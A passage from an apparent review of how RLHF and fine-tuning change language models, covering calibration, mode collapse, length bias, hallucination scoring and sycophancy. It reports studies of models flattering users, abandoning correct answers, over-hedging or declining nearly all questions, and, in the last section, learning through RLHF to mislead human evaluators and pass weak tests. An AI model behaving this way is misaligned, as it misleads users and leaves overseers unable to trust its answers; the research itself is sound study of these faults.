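| Grade-school math | LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Grade-school math | Math problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| Questions needing two facts | LIMA | 21% | 20% |
| Questions needing two facts | Similar questions | 36% | 57% |

On math, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was usually wrong. This weakens the evidence from LIMA and the three-example prompt. Both relied on preferences or another model's grades, and a model that has learned only the style of a good assistant can do well on such tests.

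Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. They conclude that the models' abilities don't all come from the original training.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. A base model may solve a problem in 1 attempt out of 10, and fine-tuning may raise this to 5 out of 10. Accuracy improves, but the model could already reach the answer. Distinguishing a new ability from a more reliable existing one would require many attempts from the base model on each problem, and the study reports accuracy instead. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* similarly objects that critics have read the hypothesis as claiming that performance should level off after very little training.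 The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to "already have" an ability.

The experiment on new facts is clearer. The team collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's knowledge ends, and fine-tuned the model on a question and answer about each. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%, partly because it had memorized the answers in training. Follow-up questions that require using the facts, such as one asking for the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023, are a better measure. Accuracy on these rose from 12% to 37%, and a copy of the model that had first trained on multi-step questions unrelated to the news reached 55%.

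The base model could not have described those events unless the prompt contained them. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge, and adding 100 facts takes negligible compute. This objection applies to OpenAI's compute argument as a general rule, but less to the rankings, because Raghavendra's team supplied the facts in full and used only supervised fine-tuning. They leave the effect of RLHF to future work.

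### One set of parameters

Fine-tuning added little knowledge, but demonstrations and RLHF change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) therefore rejects the idea that ChatGPT is an untouched base model with a polite layer on top. A separate filter that blocks certain outputs can be removed, but nobody can remove the fine-tuning to reveal a neutral core.

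His article argues for a way of describing these systems and reports no new experiment, but other results support it. InstructGPT's lower scores on public benchmarks are hard to explain if the training only added a layer, since training for one purpose evidently affected performance on other tasks. The token study cites a larger drop, in which fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on one collection of instructions cut its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8.

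His point is compatible with OpenAI's, because fine-tuning can change the whole model without adding new abilities. Much of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning adds few abilities and that its effects can't be separated from the rest of the model.

### How much a few tokens can matter

Recent studies of reasoning models show why a small number of changed tokens can be a poor measure of how much a model has changed. These studies examine reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, usually to math problems, not training on human preferences.

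*Sparse but Critical*, a study by the Qwen team, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained this way. In one version, SimpleRL, the next-token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of positions. Yet its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition, was about 25%, compared with 8% for the base model.

The team then had the base model write solutions, with the trained model choosing the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed substantially. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per solution, or just under 4%, raised the base model's accuracy to the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the solutions and the base model supplied an average of 29 tokens, and accuracy fell back to about 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader, but they changed the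 direction of the rest of the solution.

Even where the predictions differed substantially, SimpleRL's preferred token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. The Qwen team therefore describes the training as steering the model toward solutions it could already reach. That is true of each token, but less obviously true of a whole solution. If the base model gave each of the 38 tokens a one-in-three chance, the chance of it picking all of them would be about 1 in $10^{18}$. The base model sometimes reaches a correct answer by another route, but training that makes dozens of unremarkable choices reliable can produce a solution that the base model would almost never write.

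*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. Whether training on rankings also changes a few decisive tokens is an open question. The Qwen experiment can't settle it by analogy, because the effect depends on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model shifted many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

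### Instructions in French and questions about code

InstructGPT could follow kinds of instructions that its fine-tuning data barely covered. Nearly all of that data was in English, and very little of it was code. Yet the model wrote a story in French about a time-traveling frog and gave a mostly correct answer to a question about a program.

The labelers could not have taught the model French or Python with so few examples. GPT-3 had learned both from its original training text, and Ouyang and colleagues found that it could do tasks in either with more careful prompting. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model a more general habit of treating the prompt as a request. The model uses the same parameters for English and French, so a change learned from English requests can carry over to French ones. If it had learned a separate habit for each kind of request in the data, the frog prompt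 would probably still have produced more writing prompts.

The transfer was incomplete. InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, as one might expect from a model rewarded mostly for English answers. Labelers also had few chances to correct this, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often the transfer worked.

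LIMA, a different model, offers some support. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 of its responses to kinds of request that had no close match among its 1,000 training examples, such as writing a stand-up routine, and rated 45% of them excellent, compared with 50% in their main sample. Twenty responses are too few for a precise comparison, but a model that had only memorized formats should have done much worse.

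Better prompting could get GPT-3 to handle French and code, so the fine-tuning drew those abilities out. The closest thing to an addition was the model's readiness to answer a plain request of almost any kind, although GPT-3 sometimes showed that too. Ouyang and colleagues consider it important that the training carries over to tasks people didn't supervise, because having people supervise a model on every task it performs would be prohibitively expensive.

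## How the model's confidence and variety changed

Fine-tuning with RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score, but it changed how much probability the model gave each answer and how likely it was to give the same answer if asked again. An exam score doesn't show either change because it only counts right answers.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives each of ten answers an 80% probability of being right. If it is calibrated, about eight should be right. Six would suggest overconfidence, but ten answers are too few to be sure, because a calibrated model would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. Researchers therefore group many answers by confidence and check the accuracy of each group.

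Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that assigns a 25% probability to every option on a four-choice test is perfectly calibrated if it is right a quarter of the time, but its answers are no better than random guesses.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* tested calibration on part of the MMLU exam questions by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D with how often each answer was correct. The two matched closely for the base model, but the match was significantly worse after post-training (the fine-tuning that follows next-token training, including RLHF). OpenAI did not report a test of the model after training on demonstrations but before reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show which step reduced calibration.

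*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) provides the closest figures for ChatGPT's family, based on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among chosen answers to which GPT-3.5 gave an average probability of about 96%, only 55% were right. At the same level of confidence, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time. There is no matching figure for GPT-3.5's base model, so some of the overconfidence may predate fine-tuning.

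### Why rewards disturb the probabilities

Next-token training penalizes a model for having the wrong level of confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives 70% to one that turns out to be correct 60% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-(0.6 \log 0.7 + 0.4 \log 0.3) = 0.696$$

If it gave that answer 60%, the loss would be 0.673, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the probability down toward the true frequency.

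A reward has no such effect. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model gives answer A with probability $p$ and answer B otherwise. If A is right 60% of the time, the expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This is highest when $p$ is 1, so the best policy always answers A. Its probability for A is now 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. This probability now measures how often the model will say A and no longer estimates how likely A is to be correct.

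The KL penalty limits this only slightly at the strength OpenAI used for InstructGPT, so real training moves in the same direction, even if it never goes that far.

Most chatbot answers are longer than one letter, and a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. To measure confidence in such answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled several answers to each question in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, though nobody had trained them for this. The instruction-tuned versions were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

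Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned in steps before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that next-token training can correct how often a model answers "Paris" if the model can predict that frequency before it starts to write. Training has no easy way to do this when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. The researchers have fully proved one of the three steps in this argument and weaker versions of the other two.

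The chat format may account for part of the problem. Tuned models often open with a word like "Certainly", so the probabilities for their first token reveal little about the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in the chat format, so they could not separate the effects of format from those of training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

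### Stated confidence and attempts at repair

A user can also ask the model to state a probability in its reply, which avoids the distorted token probabilities, but the stated number can be wrong too. *Are language models good at making predictions* compared GPT-4's forecasts with what happened. Events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60 to 75% of the time, and events it gave a 20% chance happened about 35 to 40% of the time, so its forecasts were overconfident. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and these figures don't describe current forecasting systems.

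Cautious wording is also a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result was impossible to predict accurately, and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. OpenAI's team suspected that the model hedged partly because the instructions told labelers to reward humility. But when a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were uncertain, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at withholding an answer instead of confidently stating something false.

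The simplest fix is to relabel the confidence. If answers marked 80% are right 60% of the time, software can display 60% instead. But if fine-tuning has pushed nearly every answer to 99%, relabeling can correct the average without showing which answers are doubtful. The base model's confidence may still be lower for the doubtful answers, and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence while leaving the tuned model's parameters unchanged. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another round of fine-tuning that takes calibration into account.

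*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that these repairs are not yet part of standard training and that post-training still makes calibration worse. One reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A blind guess on a question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

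### More certain, whatever the answer

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one continuation is more certain, and it is also less varied, because it will write that continuation nearly every time. Entropy measures both. For a choice between two sentences with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

An even choice has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 choice has 0.72 and a 95–5 choice has 0.29.

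OpenAI used this measure in InstructGPT's bias tests, which included the paired sentences about the mechanic's repair. InstructGPT's entropy fell when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Lower entropy counts as more bias on these tests, but OpenAI found that the model had become more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotyped. A model that gives "her" a 95% probability has the same entropy as one that gives "his" 95%, so the lower score doesn't show that the model had become more prejudiced. The drop appeared only with the added instruction, so it also doesn't show that training on rankings always lowers entropy.

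### Why the answers become alike

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to keep producing the same few outputs when many others would do. (The mode of a distribution is its most likely value.) *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the "infamous observation" that ChatGPT seems unable to tell more than a handful of jokes.

The reward explains much of this loss of variety, because the model gets no extra reward for varying its responses. If labelers slightly prefer one coffee joke to ten others, the reward favors that joke in every conversation.

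But other training methods may also reduce variety. Some of the first widely discussed examples came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning, so *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* concluded that some other method must be able to produce the same behavior. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or decrease variety, depending on the model and the data. Some models start out more varied than the human text they are meant to match, and fine-tuning can correct that too.

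In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) separated the steps by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in different ways. They had the SFT and RLHF versions each write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts, then measured how much the summaries of a single post differed. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in both wording and meaning. There was no real difference on a third measure, which counted contradictions between summaries.

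Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries did not have the same effect, so something about training the policy against the reward must have contributed.

In return, the RLHF model performed better than the SFT model on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the RLHF model's summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles, though neither model had been trained to summarize news articles. In a separate instruction-following test, the RLHF model held up much better than the SFT model when the requests changed to sequences of several steps. This matters for a chatbot because its users will send many requests unlike those in its training data.

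The evidence on variety is limited to summaries. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the instruction-following models, and they suspect that their measures don't work well on long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model among them had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with PPO, so those answers may have been less varied to begin with.

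Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, but the summaries' quality and variety both fell. They don't explain why, but the result means developers can't count on the penalty to restore variety.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that part of the problem is in the human judgments themselves. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so labelers may prefer a more typical response even when another is just as good. The team represents this by splitting the reward into a response's true value and a bonus for being typical:

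$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a response is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

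If two responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, and only the exponent on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ changes their odds. Suppose a model tells one joke 60% of the time and another, which labelers find just as funny, 40% of the time. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 and a small bias of 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the first joke's share rises to 92%.

To check whether the bias exists, the team used a public dataset in which people had rated responses separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses to the same prompt, people tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. (The ratings use a different scale from OpenAI's reward, so these values can't be combined with InstructGPT's $\beta$.)

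Of two equally correct responses, the clearer and better organized one may be both more typical and more useful, so some of the measured bias toward typical responses may be good judgment by the raters. Either way, collecting more ratings would not remove the effect, because it doesn't come from random error.

### Getting variety back by prompting

If a tuned model favors one answer to each prompt, asking for several answers at once may bring out more of what it can write. In *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee gave the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". When the prompt asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the model gave five different ones.

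The team compared several ways of asking across a range of commercial and open models. These are average scores for variety in meaning, where 0 means that the outputs are identical and 100 is the maximum:

| Task | One output per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

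Asking for probabilities made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as they were with single requests. In one comparison, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Fine-tuning had therefore made many responses less likely, but the model could still produce them. Asking for several outputs at once somewhat lowered their quality, though less so in larger models.

Most of the gain came from asking for a list, especially for jokes. Asking for probabilities added much less, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from it. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers when asked to list up to 100, compared with 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did about one point better with probabilities. Listing valid answers is a different task from writing poems, but the simpler prompt seems to be enough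 for many purposes.

Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but rare responses in the training data or reward novelty as well as quality.

A person who asks a chatbot one question may never notice the lack of variety, and may even benefit from it. If the question has one right answer, a model that gives it every time is more useful than one that sometimes gives a different one. The lack of variety becomes a problem when many people use the same model for open-ended writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, and another in which using InstructGPT to write essays made their content less varied.

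### One assistant character

A base model can continue text by almost any speaker, but a tuned chatbot nearly always writes as a helpful, even-tempered assistant that describes itself as an AI. Lin points out that some of this voice comes from the product's cautious hidden instructions and from settings that favor likely tokens. Training also contributes, and researchers have looked for its effect inside open models.

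In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they averaged the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then looked for the directions along which the averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default character was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

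Lu and colleagues also tested this direction in two base models. They gave the models the opening "My job is to" and shifted the activations toward the assistant end. The models then more often described supportive or professional work, such as being a therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the assistant is built mainly from helpful human characters already present in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. The assistant models in the study had been through several kinds of post-training, so the study doesn't show how much of the assistant's character came from human rankings.

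In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Harmful responses were more common far from the assistant end, though moving away did not always lead to bad behavior. Keeping the activations within the assistant's usual range cut harmful responses to a set of adversarial prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

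Refusals are also part of this character. Training a model to refuse generally changes its behavior more than the knowledge stored in its parameters.

A steady character helps a chat user, who can ask about a tax form and then a recipe without setting up a suitable speaker each time. But it is a handicap in simulations, where researchers want a model to stand in for many different people. *Verbalized Sampling* tested this with conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, with models playing the person being persuaded. The models' donations matched those of real participants more closely when the models proposed several replies at each turn and the software picked one than when they replied in the usual way. With several replies to pick from, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on real conversations, although its language was still more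 complex than the participants'.

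## When raters reward the wrong thing

If labelers like an answer for a bad reason, or miss something important, the reward model learns their mistake and PPO trains the language model to repeat it. OpenAI listed several such faults when it launched ChatGPT but published no measurements of them, so the evidence on how they arise comes mostly from other models.

### Long answers

In its launch post, OpenAI called ChatGPT "often excessively verbose" and said it overused certain phrases, such as reminding users that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed over-optimization and its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. That preference is reasonable up to a point, because longer answers often are more complete, but a reward model can detect length far more easily than completeness.

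In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three public datasets. WebGPT has people's judgments of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by readers' upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote both the better and the worse reply. To separate length from other qualities, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each group.

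| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

People judging WebGPT answers chose the longer one only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores closely followed length, and nearly all of PPO's gain came from writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason that training amplified the raters' slight preference. The reward model learned little from most pairs, and the ones it came to rank confidently were mostly those where raters had chosen the longer answer.

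The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Simulated raters (OpenAI models prompted to choose between answers) preferred the new model's answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO scored 58% and 63%. The longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons despite being even longer, so training toward a target length must have changed the writing in other ways too. The simulated raters may also have favored longer answers.

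The most direct fix is to balance the data so that shorter answers win as often as longer ones. This worked well on Stack, where answers became shorter than the SFT model's and simulated raters preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than guessing, and on RLCD its scores still correlated with length. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped PPO from making progress on two of the three datasets.

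### Hedging and false premises

InstructGPT hedged unnecessarily in its answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin, perhaps because the instructions asked labelers to reward humility. Hedging is easy to recognize in a text, but whether it is justified depends on the question. A reward model that learns only to recognize hedging will also reward it in answers to questions that don't call for it.

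Raters' own tastes may favor the opposite. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on earlier work, reports that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to uncertain ones. The two accounts are compatible because what OpenAI asked for can differ from what people tend to like when left to themselves.

Ouyang and colleagues think adversarial data collection could greatly reduce the hedging. People would deliberately write prompts that trigger it, giving labelers more chances to rank a direct answer above an evasive one. The researchers suggest the same remedy for questions with false premises, such as the one about eating socks, because their training data contained few such questions.

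ChatGPT seems to handle false premises better than InstructGPT did. In an example from the launch post, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example and did not say which change in training caused the difference.

### Confident falsehoods

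OpenAI gave three reasons why it was hard to stop ChatGPT from writing plausible but incorrect answers. First, reinforcement learning had no source of truth, because the reward reflected what labelers preferred. Second, training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer. Third, human demonstrators may write answers using facts the model hasn't learned, which can teach it to guess.

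*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) illustrates the second problem in models that search for information before answering. When reinforcement learning gave a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining to answer, the model ended up declining 99.9% of questions. Presumably it was wrong so often early in training that declining was the easiest way to get any reward. After supervised fine-tuning with refusals in 20% of the training examples, the model declined only 13% of questions. Its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 53.0% to 51.2%, while wrong answers fell from 47% to about 36%.

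A newer paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), argues that some false statements originate before human feedback, because next-token training makes them unavoidable in a good base model. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a base model will invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

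Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks reward guessing, including nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

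points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, shows how much the scoring rule matters. These are two of its models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

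| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But if each mistake subtracted one point, as with a 50% target, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

The benchmark explanation would apply even to a company that never used human raters, so it can't show how much the rankings contributed. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF reduces some false statements, such as common misconceptions. But InstructGPT made up information more often than the SFT models, so the ranking step may have made that problem worse.

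For questions with known answers, developers can now supply the missing source of truth. *KARL* (2026) describes methods that give different rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and declining. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$, the model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed $\lambda$ gives only one level of caution, and instead trains the model to follow an explicit confidence target. These methods need a way to mark an answer right or wrong, so they help less with a biography or a piece of advice that mixes dozens of claims.

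### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants, including gpt-3.5-turbo, the API version of ChatGPT. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. They also gave up correct answers when challenged. GPT-4 named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologized and switched to India when the user doubted it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

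To see whether human feedback encourages this, the team examined 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted people's choices with the formula

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

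where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature mattered to the raters. This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also counted in a response's favor, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

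A harder test used 266 popular misconceptions. The team wrote short corrections and had a model generate longer ones with explanations. The model also generated persuasive responses that agreed with the user's mistake. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable response, but for the most difficult misconceptions it scored the agreeable response higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and the agreeable responses were unusually persuasive because the team had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

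Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training probably contributed too.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's best-known case of sycophancy came from users' ratings rather than paid labelers' rankings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a later ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

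According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

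A labeler who ranks replies to a stranger's business plan has little personal reason to prefer the flattering one, but a user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up is the person it flattered. User ratings may therefore be riskier to use as a reward than the rankings OpenAI collected in 2022, even though they come from the people the product is meant to serve.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. No test required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault those ratings encouraged.

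OpenAI first changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, then restored the previous model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

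### How much sycophancy comes from preferences

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge both how agreeable a response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three sets of human preferences:

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
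|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was small and often appropriate, which weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery. It also depended on who was judging. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

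A small preference among raters can still matter after training. Raters' preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is about as strong as the preference for length in WebGPT, which the reward model greatly exaggerated. It is less clear whether reward models generally exaggerate agreement also, because the results with Claude 2 were mixed.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. They used three tests: whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it agrees with the user's stated opinions, and whether it is too eager to protect the user's self-image when giving advice. These are the average scores across the three models, where higher is more sycophantic:

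| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pressure | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protecting self-image | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The later rise in agreement with opinions came mostly from Olmo 3, whose score increased by almost 12 points in a stage that used automatically checked answers.

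These results are good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT's rankings contributed to it. The three models learned from preferences through DPO or a similar method, not PPO with a reward model. Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on raters' tastes indirectly. OpenAI says its fine-tuning data now includes responses written by existing models, and if raters' preferences shaped those models, a new model can learn the same habits by imitation.

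Sycophancy can increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

### Learning to convince the rater

People can spot flattery if they look for it, but a model could also learn to make its wrong answers harder to recognize, which would raise its ratings without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

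In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The team trained the model with PPO against two different reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and the team paid them more for correct decisions.

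The second task was programming. The team had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had typically written two or three simple tests. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments before RLHF | After | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After |
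|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more answers after RLHF, but the models' accuracy barely improved. With the second reading reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they compare how convincing the mistakes were.

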